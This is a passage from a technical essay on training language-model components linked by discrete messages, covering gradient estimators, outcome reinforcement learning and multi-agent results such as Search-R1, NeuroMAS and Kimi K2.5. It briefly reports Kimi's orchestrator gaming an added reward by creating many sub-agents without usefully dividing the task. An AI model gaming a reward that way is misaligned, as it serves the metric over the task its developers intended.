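| Blend at τ = 10 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Blend at τ = 1 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Blend at τ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

With the Gumbel-max trick, the sender would send "icy". With the plain Gumbel-softmax estimator, the sender instead sends the whole blend in the forward step. In the backward step, the software applies the ordinary chain rule through the receiver, the blend and the sender. As with the relaxed model in REBAR, the gradient is biased for the real system, which has to send one word.

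Jang and colleagues also proposed a straight-through version for cases where the message must be discrete. In the forward step, the sender sends the winning word, "icy". In the backward step, the software multiplies the receiver's slope at "icy" by the rate at which the blend, computed from the same noise, changes with the parameters.

A low temperature keeps the blend close to a real message but makes the gradients erratic. For a one-bit sender with p = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, the rate at which the blend changes with θ is below 0.005 in about 95 percent of draws and can reach 25 in the rest. A high temperature gives steadier gradients, but for a system less like the real one. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training to a small value above zero.

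The receiver on which the straight-through rule failed also shows how the two versions of Gumbel-softmax differ. At p = 0.5 and τ = 1, the plain Gumbel-softmax gradient averages 0.33. This is higher than the true value of 0.25 but has the right sign, because the blends fall between 0 and 1 and so include the receiver's steep climb in the middle. The straight-through version averages −0.36 and has the wrong sign at every temperature, because it still uses the receiver's slopes only at 0 and 1.

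Jang and colleagues tested the estimators on small images of handwritten digits. In one task, a network predicted the bottom half of a digit from the top half, using two layers of 20 random variables with ten options each. The average loss, where lower is better, was 73.1 with a score-function estimator, 61.8 with the straight-through rule, 59.7 with straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 59.0 with plain Gumbel-softmax. These results are ten years old, and the score-function estimator was a fairly weak baseline. When the network used binary variables instead, the loss was 58.9 with MuProp, a score-function method with a control variate, and 58.5 with plain Gumbel-softmax.

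### Reducing the noise and the bias

Many different noise draws would have made "icy" win, and each would have given a different blend for the backward step. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus, Maddison and Krause, 2020) reduces this variation by keeping the word the sender sent, drawing several more sets of noise under which that word would still have won, and averaging the resulting rates of change. The receiver still runs only once.

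Statisticians call this kind of averaging Rao-Blackwellization. It leaves the mean of the estimates unchanged, so the bias at any given temperature stays the same, and it cannot increase their variance. Any reduction in variance lets developers use a lower temperature, where the bias is smaller. Paulus and colleagues found the largest gains at low temperatures and with few samples per update.

Liu and colleagues worked on the bias instead. They proved that the straight-through rule, on average, replaces the difference in score between two messages with the receiver's slope at one of them. Their method, ReinMax (2023), uses the average of the slopes at both messages. It still runs the receiver only once per estimate, because over many runs each message takes both positions in the comparison.

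For f(x) = x², the slopes at 0 and 1 are 0 and 2, and their average of 1 is exactly the true difference in score. ReinMax also solves the problem Tucker and colleagues used to demonstrate bias, where the loss is (b − 0.45)² and 0 is the better message. The slopes are −0.9 at 0 and 1.1 at 1. The straight-through estimate averages to zero at p = 0.45, so the sender settles there and keeps mixing the two messages. The average of the two slopes is 0.1, the true difference in loss. When Liu and colleagues trained 128 such bits, the straight-through rule did poorly and ReinMax came close to the best possible result.

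They also trained variational autoencoders, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a few discrete codes and a decoder reconstructs it. The encoder and decoder are a small sender and receiver pair trained on one measure. Across six configurations on handwritten digits, the average training loss was 116.7 for the straight-through rule, 105.2 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 103.2 for ReinMax. The gain was less clear on ListOps, a set of nested arithmetic expressions that a network must learn to parse. ReinMax reached 68.1 percent accuracy and straight-through Gumbel-softmax 67.3 percent, but results varied by more than a point from run to run. On simpler problems, with few variables and large batches, score-function methods did better than ReinMax.

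ReinMax reduces bias but adds noise. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax's gradient estimates in a small autoencoder, against 2.7 for the straight-through rule. They proposed two variants. ReinMax-Rao applies the averaging of Paulus and colleagues to the noisiest part of the formula, and ReinMax-CV uses a control variate. With eight variables of 64 options each, ReinMax-Rao lowered the training loss from 101.1 to 100.2. With 24 variables of four options each, plain ReinMax performed best. The gains are small and were measured on a dataset of handwritten digits. The extra sampling also makes such estimators roughly three times slower.

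Wang and Bui also explain why this approach is hard to improve. Averaging the slopes at the two ends is like estimating the area under a curve with a straight line between its endpoints. For f(x) = x − 0.5 sin(2πx), the slopes at x = 0 and x = 1 are both 1 − π, so their average is negative even though f(1) is greater than f(0). A better estimate would need either the slope halfway between two messages, which means giving the receiver a blend of them, or second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

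### What the receiver has to allow

All of these methods require the slope of the final measure with respect to the message. Every step between the two must therefore be differentiable or have a smooth stand-in, and the trainer must be able to backpropagate through it. In the search system, the developer cannot backpropagate through a closed search engine, so they cannot train the query writer with these methods even if they own the answer writer.

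The final measure also has to be smooth. A score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no useful slope, so the developer would need a different measure, such as the probability that the answer writer assigns to the reference answer.

Plain Gumbel-softmax also requires the receiver to accept blends. A language model converts each text fragment into a list of numbers, so it can process a blend of 43 percent "frozen" and 53 percent "icy" by taking a weighted average of their lists. But its training included no such averages, so its response may be a poor guide to how it handles either word. Some receivers cannot use a blend. Paulus and colleagues excluded plain Gumbel-softmax from their ListOps experiments, where the message is a parse tree that determines the order of the calculations.

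Straight-through versions avoid this requirement because the receiver gets only real messages. But they rely on the receiver's slopes at those messages, and the sine example shows that a receiver can behave well on real messages without having useful slopes there.

Two language models must also split text into the same tokens, or the developer needs a differentiable way to convert between their vocabularies. Otherwise, the gradient for a token in the receiver's vocabulary has no direct counterpart in the sender's.

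These conditions are easiest to meet when one developer owns the whole chain. For example, a speech recognizer could turn a recording into a transcript, and a speech synthesizer could turn the transcript back into sound. A differentiable loss could measure the difference between the two recordings, and a straight-through estimator could carry its gradient back through the transcript to the recognizer. The developer could then train the recognizer on untranscribed recordings.

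### Early experiments with agents that learn a code

The first experiments on passing gradients through learned messages used small networks trained from scratch and are now mainly of historical interest. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) studied cooperative games in which each agent sees only part of the situation and the agents must invent a code. One game was based on a riddle about a hundred prisoners who enter a room one at a time and can communicate only by leaving a light on or off.

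"Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" compared two methods. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), each agent learns to predict the future reward for each message it could send, and usually sends the one with the highest predicted reward. No gradient passes between agents. If the sender finds a useful message but the receiver misreads it, the reward is low, and the sender learns not to send that message again.

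In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the message is a real number during training. DIAL adds random noise to it and uses a sigmoid to map the result to between 0 and 1. The receiver's error then passes back through the sigmoid to the sender. After training, the agent sends a 1 if its number is positive and a 0 otherwise. Foerster and colleagues found that a lot of noise was essential for good performance, probably because noise makes intermediate values hard to tell apart and so pushes the sender towards messages that lose little when rounded.

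They reported that these methods could solve the games. They also argued that DIAL needs less trial and error because the sender learns from the gradient how to change each part of its message, whereas in RIAL it learns only about the message it chose. DIAL is particularly relevant to the barrier argument because the finished agents exchange only discrete bits. Someone who inspected only the finished system would see a non-differentiable interface and could not tell that gradients had crossed it during training.

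Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, compared straight-through Gumbel-softmax with REINFORCE. A sender saw a photograph and wrote a message of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. A receiver had to use the message to pick that photograph out of 128. Havrylov and Titov gave REINFORCE a moving-average baseline and tuned its learning rate.

REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates to converge, and it ended with a lower success rate at every message length except one symbol. Havrylov and Titov suggested that an unbiased estimator may matter more than a steady one when the task is as easy as the one-symbol case. With plain Gumbel-softmax, communication success fell by up to 20 percent when they switched from blends in training to discrete symbols in testing. The straight-through version avoids this gap because the receiver gets discrete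 symbols throughout.

They also checked whether the bias mattered. A small enough step in a biased direction still improves the result if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true gradient. After 400 updates, the angle was below 90 degrees more than 99 percent of the time, so the sign reversal in the sine example was very rare in this game.

Other researchers ranked the methods differently on similar games. *EGG*, a toolkit for such experiments, offers Gumbel-softmax, REINFORCE, and a hybrid that trains the receiver by backpropagation and the sender by REINFORCE. In preliminary tests for *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), a hybrid of this kind converged faster and more stably than either Gumbel-softmax or REINFORCE alone. Havrylov and Titov also noted that ordinary backpropagation can train the receiver, so the disagreement probably comes from differences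 in tasks and tuning, and the speed advantage of Gumbel-softmax seems to depend on the setting.

### Why long texts are harder

In the photograph game, straight-through Gumbel-softmax needed fewer updates as the maximum message length increased. But the agents could invent any code, and their messages had at most 14 symbols. A language model that writes several paragraphs for another model faces at least four further difficulties.

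Each fragment that a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so an early fragment affects the final score partly through every later one. A straight-through estimator has to approximate a discrete step at each fragment, and the errors can build up from one fragment to the next.

Whole-word changes also make the slopes less reliable. The slope estimates what would happen if the sender mixed a little "icy" into "frozen", but the real alternative is to replace the whole word, after which the sender might write a different sentence. With plain Gumbel-softmax, every other position in the message is also a blend, which Andriyash and colleagues identified as a separate source of bias. They showed how to remove the bias from relaxing the variable being adjusted, but the bias from relaxing the others remained.

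Memory is a practical problem. Storing a text of 1,000 fragments takes 1,000 numbers, but storing 1,000 blends over a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 50 million. The software must also keep the intermediate results of every writing step to work backwards through them. With a score-function estimator, the developer can generate the text first and then compute the gradient of its log-probability in a single pass over the finished text.

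Real messages also involve discrete choices about structure, such as when to stop writing, whether to call a tool, and where to put the markers that a parser uses. Slightly increasing the weight on a closing marker does not make a query slightly shorter.

### Training a retriever through its choice of documents

A system can avoid most of these difficulties if the discrete step is a choice from a short list. *CLaRa* (He, Bai et al., 2025) trains such a system to answer questions from Wikipedia. The paper states premise (2) in similar words, then uses a straight-through estimator to train the retriever and the answer writer on one loss.

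A compressor model, frozen before joint training begins, turns each document into a small set of vectors. A second model, the query reasoner, turns the question into vectors of the same kind. The system then scores 20 candidate documents by how similar their vectors are to the question's. In the forward step, it passes the vectors of the highest-scoring documents to the answer writer. In the backward step, it computes gradients as if the answer writer had received a mixture of all the candidates, weighted by a softmax of their scores. Joint training updates both the query reasoner and the answer writer, and its only training signal is the probability the answer writer gives to the reference answer.

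The query reasoner learned to choose documents well without labels showing which were relevant. In one test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the candidates always included the relevant documents. The trained system placed 96.2 percent of these in its top five, compared with 85.9 percent for the strongest separately trained ranking model. This is good evidence that a useful gradient passed through the discrete choice.

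The results for final answers are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. He and colleagues write that their system surpasses DRO, a jointly trained system that passes documents as text, on the Natural Questions dataset, with an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 51.41 against 51.01. Their results table gives 50.89 for that version. Averaged over four datasets, it scored 40.3 and DRO 42.0, although the answer writer in the new system received inputs 16 times shorter. He and colleagues class DRO as a reinforcement learning method and criticize such methods as unstable and resource-intensive, but DRO's scores show that a retriever and an answer writer can be trained together without a relaxed document choice.

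The choice of 20 documents is also a much narrower interface than a written message. To pass the gradient across it, He and colleagues replaced both the written query and the document text with vectors. A reviewer can still see which documents the system picked and read the originals, but can no longer read the query. He and colleagues had to use a special decoding technique to find out what the query vectors contained.

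## Outcome reinforcement learning across text interfaces

Developers who want to keep the messages readable can use the score-function estimator instead of a relaxation. They usually do this through outcome reinforcement learning, which trains a system on a reward computed only from its final result. Developers now use this method on language models that search, call tools and direct other models, so we can use working systems to test premise (3), that components separated by discrete messages cannot be jointly optimized.

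Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write in *Search-R1* that search is non-differentiable, which makes end-to-end gradient descent "inapplicable". They then train a language model to use a search engine, rewarding it only for correct final answers.

### One training step of GRPO

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular form of outcome reinforcement learning. It runs the system several times on the same task and uses the average score of those runs as the baseline. Suppose that in our search system, the query writer and the answer writer are separate models that the developer can train, and another company owns the search tool.

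The software first gives the system the same question several times. Both models sample their text, so the runs differ. It then scores only the final answers. With four runs, the result might look like this.

| Run | Query | Do the passages contain the date? | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Danube Vienna frozen over year | Yes | 1 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Danube ice Vienna history | Yes | 0 | −0.58 |
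| 3 | Danube freezing temperature | No | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Vienna river winter | No | 0 | −0.58 |

The software computes each run's advantage by subtracting the group's average score, 0.25, from the run's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, 0.43. It then multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of the text each model wrote in that run. The resulting update makes the query and answer from run 1 more probable and those from the other three runs less probable.

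As with any shared score, some of these changes are mistakes that average out only over many runs. In run 2, for example, the query found the date but the answer writer misread it, and the query still gets the same penalty as the useless queries in runs 3 and 4.

Unlike the leave-one-out baseline, the group average includes the run's own score. With four runs, this only makes each difference three quarters as large, so run 1 is 0.75 above the baseline instead of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation has a greater effect, because it gives more weight to questions that the system nearly always gets right or wrong. In groups of eight, for example, it scales up the differences about 1.5 times as much for a question with one success as for a question with four. GRPO therefore does not follow the exact gradient of the average score.

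Running the system is slow, so the software usually makes several small updates from one batch of runs. After the first update, the models assign different probabilities to the texts than when they wrote them. GRPO therefore divides each fragment's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it. At the first update this ratio is 1 for every fragment, so the gradient is the advantage times ∇log p.

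GRPO also limits how much one batch can change a fragment's probability. If the limit is 20 percent and a fragment starts at a probability of 0.60, a successful run stops raising that probability once it passes 0.72, and a failed run stops lowering it once it falls below 0.48. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, usually the model as it was before this training, which discourages queries that the reference copy would almost never write.

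### Why the loss leaves out text from a tool

Many search systems use one model both to write queries and to use the results. The model writes a query, the program pauses it and inserts the retrieved passages, and the model then continues. The resulting text may contain 100 tokens written by the model and 500 supplied by the search tool. Unless the developer prevents it, the training software treats all 600 as the model's own writing.

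The 500 retrieved fragments do not belong in the gradient calculation, because the search tool's term drops out. Including them would change how likely the model is to write such passages itself, so after a successful run it would become more likely to produce encyclopedia text. A baseline would not fix this, because the proof that baselines add no bias assumes that the model sampled the text from its own distribution.

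Developers therefore mask the retrieved fragments by giving them zero weight in the loss. Jin and colleagues also leave them out of the penalty for moving away from the reference copy.

The passages still affect training. The model reads them before it writes the answer, so the gradient for the answer depends on them. They also affect the final score, which determines whether the query becomes more or less probable. The query writer can therefore adapt to a particular search engine even though the loss excludes the text the engine returns.

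In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 43.1 percent of questions correctly with the mask and 34.3 percent without it, averaged over seven datasets. However, removing the tool's text from the gradient may not be the only reason for this improvement. In *SSRL* (2025), the model acts as the search engine and writes the "retrieved" information itself. That text belongs in the gradient, so masking it removes part of the training signal, but masking still improved performance. This may be because a long block of text adds more noise than useful information about what led to the score.

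### What Search-R1 learned from final answers

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to a fixed number of times, and each search returned three passages. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The models got no reward for writing a good query, for searching, or for using the required format.

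The best 7-billion-parameter model reached the 43.1 percent average. An untrained model that received passages from the same search engine reached 30.4 percent, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without search reached 27.6 percent. The model trained with search used it more often as training went on. Its training questions came from only two of the seven datasets, but it also beat the untrained model on the other five.

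The paper summarizes this as a 41 percent improvement, which is the relative gain for the better of two starting models. The other, which had already been trained to follow instructions, reached 38.5 percent, a relative gain of about 27 percent. The smaller models gained less. The better of them reached 32.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for the untrained system.

These results come from proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a learned critic instead of GRPO's group average. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many training steps, while PPO stayed stable. GRPO's final scores were about one point higher for three of the four starting models and eight points lower for the fourth. *ReSearch* (2025) also used GRPO to train language models to search, without labelled examples of how to reason with a search engine.

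These experiments show that a score on the final answer can be used to train a model to write search queries, even though gradients cannot pass through the search engine. They are weaker evidence against (3), because training changed only one model's parameters, although that model both wrote the queries and answered the questions.

### Which weights change

A developer with several components that exchange text can give each its own parameters (weights) and train them all, train one component while the others stay frozen, or use one set of weights for several roles.

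Training separate weights on one final score would be the clearest counterexample to (3). SiriuS, a system in Lee and colleagues' survey, comes close. It gives each language model a role, such as physicist or mathematician, and records the dialogue in runs that scored well. It then fine-tunes each model on its own inputs and outputs from those runs. This closely resembles a score-function update with a reward of 1 for the runs it keeps and 0 for the rest, although SiriuS also reworks failed runs with feedback from another agent. MAPoRL, another system in the survey, trains language models that debate one another. Its reward depends on both the final result and a trained verifier's scores for each model's contributions.

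Training one component against frozen ones is not joint optimization, although it puts that component under the full optimization pressure of the final score.

In systems with shared weights, such as Search-R1, one model plays several roles and learns from the text it wrote in each. Sharing weights saves memory, but a developer could not update one role without affecting the others. For example, an update that improves the answers may also change how the model writes queries. Someone could still check the roles separately by comparing questions with queries. Whether this training counts as joint optimization depends on whether we treat the roles as separate components.

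### NeuroMAS: separate weights and one final reward

In *NeuroMAS*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested (3) directly. They arranged language models in layers, like the units of a neural network, but had them pass text instead of numbers. They call each position a node. Each first-layer node reads the question and writes a message to each node in the next layer. Later nodes read the question and the messages sent to them, and an output node writes the final answer.

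No node has a role such as planner or critic. Each node's instructions describe the layout, the node's place in it, and the format for its messages. A parser splits the node's text into separate messages, but if the format is wrong, it sends all the text to the first recipient.

All the nodes share a frozen language model. Training updates only each node's own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how the model behaves. In the main experiments, the shared model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and the smallest system had 6.9 million trainable parameters across three adapters.

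Lu and colleagues use REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline, not GRPO. After each run, every node gets the same reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. To keep long messages from dominating, the software averages each node's log-probability over the fragments that node wrote.

The tested systems make three, five or seven model calls per question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a simple average in the last column. GPTSwarm had the highest average of the methods that don't train the model. MALT trains a fixed team of a generator, a verifier and a refiner, and CoLLM-CC trains several models with one central critic.

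| System | Calls | Science | Navigation | Algebra | Physics | Medicine | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained single model | 1 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 23.3 |
| GPTSwarm | 11 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 32.2 |
| Single model, reinforcement learning | 1 | 46.0 | 42.0 | 29.0 | 24.5 | 43.0 | 17.7 | 33.7 |
| MALT | 3 | 53.5 | 43.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 29.3 | 38.4 |
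| CoLLM-CC | 3 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 33.0 | 29.9 | 39.0 |
| NeuroMAS-3 | 3 | 56.5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| NeuroMAS-5 | 5 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 39.2 | 41.5 | 29.9 | 41.9 |
| NeuroMAS-7 | 7 | 53.5 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 43.5 | 31.7 | 43.5 |

The most informative comparison is between NeuroMAS-3 and the single model trained by reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues gave the single model a larger adapter so that each had 6.9 million trainable parameters, and they used the same frozen model and training method for both. NeuroMAS-3 averaged 43.9 percent and the single model 33.7 percent, so the number of trainable parameters does not explain the difference.

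But NeuroMAS-3 also makes three calls where the single model makes one, and each call can produce up to 200 fragments. Lu and colleagues tested whether the extra calls mattered on the algebra questions by sampling three answers from the trained single model and taking a majority vote. This raised the single model's score from 29 to 37 percent, just short of the 39 percent for NeuroMAS-3, so most of the gain on algebra might come from the extra calls. With seven calls each, however, the vote reached only 32 percent, while NeuroMAS-7 reached 42 percent.

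They also prove that a system of components can need fewer parameters than a single model to reach the same accuracy. The proof assumes that the task splits into simpler parts and that a single model's error falls more slowly as it gains parameters. They note that the result concerns the best possible parameters and does not guarantee that training finds them.

The evidence from larger models is limited. With a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, NeuroMAS-3 scored 15.2 percent on a recent mathematics competition, and no other method scored above 9.1 percent. The competition has only 33 problems, so NeuroMAS-3 solved five and the other methods solved at most three.

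These results refute (3) as a claim about what is possible, because three to seven components with separate weights, linked only by text, improved together on one final score. MALT and CoLLM-CC also train text-linked components and beat the single trained model on average. The results are much weaker evidence about large systems, because the main experiments used a very small language model and short messages.

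### Growing a system from a smaller one

On the navigation task, larger systems did worse when Lu and colleagues trained all the nodes from scratch. Accuracy fell from 45.5 percent with three calls to 41.0 percent with five and 40.5 percent with seven. They then grew the larger systems from smaller ones. They copied the trained three-call system's adapters into the five-call system, added new adapters that initially had no effect, and continued training. They repeated the process to reach seven calls. The grown five-call system scored 48.0 percent and the seven-call system 51.0 percent.

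Growing the system seems to help mainly because training starts from useful adapters, rather than because the trained nodes had learned to communicate and kept this ability as the system grew. Lu and colleagues tested this by putting the trained adapters in the wrong places in the five-call system. The system reached 46 percent with the two layers swapped and 47.5 percent with both trained adapters in the second layer, close to the 48 percent for the correct placement and well above the 41 percent for training from scratch.

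The navigation results only weakly support a general rule about growth. The task requires a yes or no, so guessing would get about half right, and the best grown system reached only 51.0 percent. Five of the seven untrained methods scored exactly 40.5 percent, as did the largest system trained from scratch. This would happen if the model gave the same answer to almost every question. Always giving the opposite answer would then score 59.5 percent. On the science questions, accuracy fell from 56.5 to 53.5 percent as the system grew from three calls to seven.

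In a smaller experiment on the science questions, Lu and colleagues used half as many training steps and repeated each run with a second random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). With the standard instructions, changing the seed moved the accuracy of the three-call system from 48.3 to 43.3 percent. Removing the lines that state each node's place in the layout raised the average accuracy across all sizes from 45 to 50 percent. That information doesn't seem necessary, although two seeds are too few to show that removing it helps.

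### What the nodes learned to do

According to premise (4), joint optimization can make a component lose a role that people can state and check. NeuroMAS starts without such roles, so any differences in what its nodes do have to come from training.

Lu and colleagues looked for differences between the adapters by measuring how far each one moved the model's probabilities for the next fragment from those of the frozen model, with zero meaning no change. The first-layer adapter scored 0.037 on first-layer inputs, and the second-layer adapter scored 0.0045 on second-layer inputs. Both scored less than 0.001 on inputs from other positions. But an adapter trained on only one kind of input will probably have its largest effect there. The measurement therefore shows that adapters specialize by position, but it doesn't show that each node does a distinct job.

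The recorded messages illustrate what the nodes do. One question was about the mass of a mixture of 25 grams of salt and 1,000 grams of water. Both first-layer nodes listed the four options and chose 975 grams. The second-layer nodes added the two masses and chose 1,025 grams, and the output node gave the same answer. In another example, the second-layer nodes gave different answers and the output node chose the right answer.

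The messages in these examples are readable English, so training on the final score did not turn them into a private code. A reviewer would still struggle to check the first-layer nodes, because no one wrote down what they should do. If a first-layer node sends a wrong answer and a later node corrects it, the system still succeeds, and the reviewer cannot tell whether the first node failed at its task.

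### Training one component against frozen ones

In *MAESTRO*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a multi-agent system by updating only the central agent's weights. Several execution agents each write multiple candidate solutions. The central agent chooses one and explains why, and the execution agents see the choice and explanation before the next round.

Freezing the other agents limits what training can achieve. Suppose a group of candidates contains a correct solution with probability p, and the central agent then chooses a correct one with probability q. The chance of success in that round is pq, so if p is 0.6, even a perfect central agent succeeds only 60 percent of the time. Training mainly raises q, although a better choice can also help the execution agents find a correct solution in the next round.

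With an 8-billion-parameter model, the system averaged 51.4 percent over six benchmarks before training and 53.4 percent after GRPO. Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO works poorly here because it gives the same advantage to the central agent's choice and to its explanation, so a long-winded explanation gets credit whenever the choice is correct. Their method applies the reward only to the fragments that state the choice and trains the explanations with a separate ranking loss. With this method, the system averaged 54.7 percent. They note that also training the execution agents might improve the system further.

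Moonshot AI used a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. Its model Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, which divides a task among sub-agents that it creates. According to the Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the developers trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. They used frozen copies from earlier stages of training as sub-agents and excluded the sub-agents' text from the loss. To save computation, they started with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

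The developers give two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. The first is credit assignment, because the correctness of the final answer does not show which sub-agents did their part well. The second is that training everything together was likely to be unstable. Freezing removes the separate update that each sub-agent would otherwise get from the final score. They also say that they treat the sub-agents' outputs as observations "rather than differentiable decision points", but those outputs are text and would not be differentiable even if the developers trained the sub-agents.

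Both reasons apply to end-to-end training whatever kind of message connects the components. They suggest that (3) is too strong as a claim about what is possible but describes a real difficulty for developers.

The final score alone was not enough to train the orchestrator either. The orchestrator tended to do all the work itself, which the developers call serial collapse. They added a reward for creating sub-agents, but this encouraged the orchestrator to create many without dividing the task usefully. A further reward for finished subtasks discouraged that. The developers gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero, so by the end of training only the result of the task was rewarded.

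They also set a step limit that favours parallel work. When several sub-agents run at once, only the longest run counts toward the limit. For example, if the orchestrator takes one step and then starts three sub-agents that take 10, 20 and 30 steps, the total is 31 steps instead of 61. The orchestrator therefore benefits from adding a sub-agent only if doing so shortens the longest run.

On broad search tasks, the system raised its F1 score from 72.8 percent with a single agent to 79.0 percent with sub-agents and finished up to 4.5 times faster. This comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of having more agents. However, the developers report that accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose during training, which is more direct evidence that the orchestrator learned from the reward.

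### Laboratory systems and deployed products

NeuroMAS, Search-R1 and MAESTRO are research experiments on standard tests, but Kimi K2.5's orchestrator is part of a product. Kimi's launch announcement offered the system, called Agent Swarm, as a beta on its website, with up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls per task. Kimi's later help page, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, names the same training method for the next version, K2.6, which can direct up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps.

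Other companies also sell systems in which one model directs others, but we cannot infer from a product's design how the company trained it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of this field, counts Kimi K2.5 as the only public industrial case in its collection that discloses reinforcement learning of the orchestrator, though companies may do more joint training than they publish. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming assistant, describes sub-agents, but the survey does not take this as evidence that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train the model to direct them.

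In the deployed system with the clearest public record, only the orchestrator learned from the final score, so the components were not optimized jointly. But the orchestrator still sends instructions to the sub-agents as text, and the developers trained it to write whatever instructions improved the final result.

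## What crossing the boundary costs in variance and samples

NeuroMAS showed that developers can train text-linked components on one final score, but this may take so many runs that few developers will do it. This weaker version of (3) has some support from a real product, since Kimi's developers froze their sub-agents partly to avoid unstable training. Its strength depends on how many runs the training needs and what each run costs.

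### Many senders, one score

Suppose K senders each send one bit. Like the sender in the earlier two-message example, each has one parameter θ and sends a 1 with probability p = sigmoid(θ). Every probability starts at 0.5. The reward is the number of ones, and the baseline is the average reward, K/2.

Each sender's true gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.25, however many other senders there are, because a 1 always adds exactly one point. To estimate this gradient from a single run, the software multiplies the reward minus K/2 by the sender's own bit minus 0.5. Write x for a bit minus 0.5, so every x is either 0.5 or −0.5. The estimate for sender 1 is then

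x₁ × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K) = x₁² + x₁ × (x₂ + … + x_K).

The term x₁² is always 0.25, which is the true gradient. The rest is noise from the other senders' bits, which averages to zero. Each of the other K − 1 senders adds 1/16 to the variance, so the variance of the estimate is (K − 1)/16.

With 11 senders, the standard deviation is about 0.79, more than three times the gradient. Averaging over N runs divides the variance by N, so the developer needs 100(K − 1) runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient, or 1,000 runs for 11 senders. Each sender sends a message in every run, so the total number of messages grows roughly with the square of K, from 200 with two senders to 11,000 with 11.

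A pathwise gradient, computed here with the straight-through rule, is 0.25 in every run. The reward rises by 1 per unit of any bit, and p changes by 0.25 per unit of θ, so the rule multiplies 1 by 0.25 whatever the other senders do. The rule is biased in general, but it is exact here because the reward is linear in each bit.

### Sparse rewards and long messages

Suppose instead that the reward is 1 if every bit is a 1, and 0 otherwise. With 11 senders, the reward is 1 in one run out of 2,048. Each sender's gradient shrinks to 1/4,096, because its bit matters only when the other ten are all ones. The table shows how many runs are needed to estimate one sender's gradient to within a tenth of its value.

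| Reward | Estimator | 2 senders | 11 senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ones | Score function, average reward as baseline | 100 | 1,000 |
| Number of ones | Straight-through | 1 | 1 |
| 1 if all bits are ones | Score function, average reward as baseline | 200 | 204,600 |
| 1 if all bits are ones | Straight-through | 100 | 102,300 |

To use the straight-through rule on the sparse reward, the developer writes the reward as the product of the bits so that it has a slope. But that slope is zero unless the other ten senders all sent a 1, so 1,023 runs out of 1,024 give no information. The score-function estimator needs only twice as many runs as the straight-through rule. Most of the runs are needed because the reward is sparse, and a differentiable interface of this kind would not change that.

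Longer messages increase the number of runs needed in the same way as extra senders. The calculation is the same for one sender that writes 11 bits as for 11 senders that write one bit each. If the reward is the number of ones, two senders that each write 500 fair bits would need 99,900 runs.

Real text is less noisy than this, because a language model gives many of the fragments it writes a probability close to 1. A bit that is 1 with probability 0.99 adds about a twenty-fifth as much variance to the other estimates as a fair bit.

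A single model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer has the same noise problem, even though it has no interface with another component. Developers routinely train such models by reinforcement learning on the correctness of the answer, and this is often the realistic alternative to joint training. Compared with that, splitting the work between components increases variance and requires more samples only if it adds random choices or makes credit assignment harder.

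### Adding agents

The growth with K in the sender example is close to a general rule. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to estimate one agent's gradient. The first uses the expected reward given every agent's action, and the second averages that reward over the other agents' possible actions. Both estimates have the same mean, but the first also contains noise from the other agents' choices.

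For a task with one step and K agents, they proved that this noise adds at most

(K − 1) × (εB)²

to the variance. Here ε is the most that any agent's choice can move the expected reward away from the average over that agent's choices, with the other agents' choices fixed. B is the largest possible size of the gradient of this agent's log-probability. In the sender example, both are 0.5, so the bound is (K − 1)/16, exactly the variance calculated above.

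For longer tasks, the upper bound on the variance increases by a factor of 1/(1 − γ²), where γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, this makes the bound about 50 times larger. The variance itself can grow more slowly than the bound if most agents' choices rarely affect the reward.

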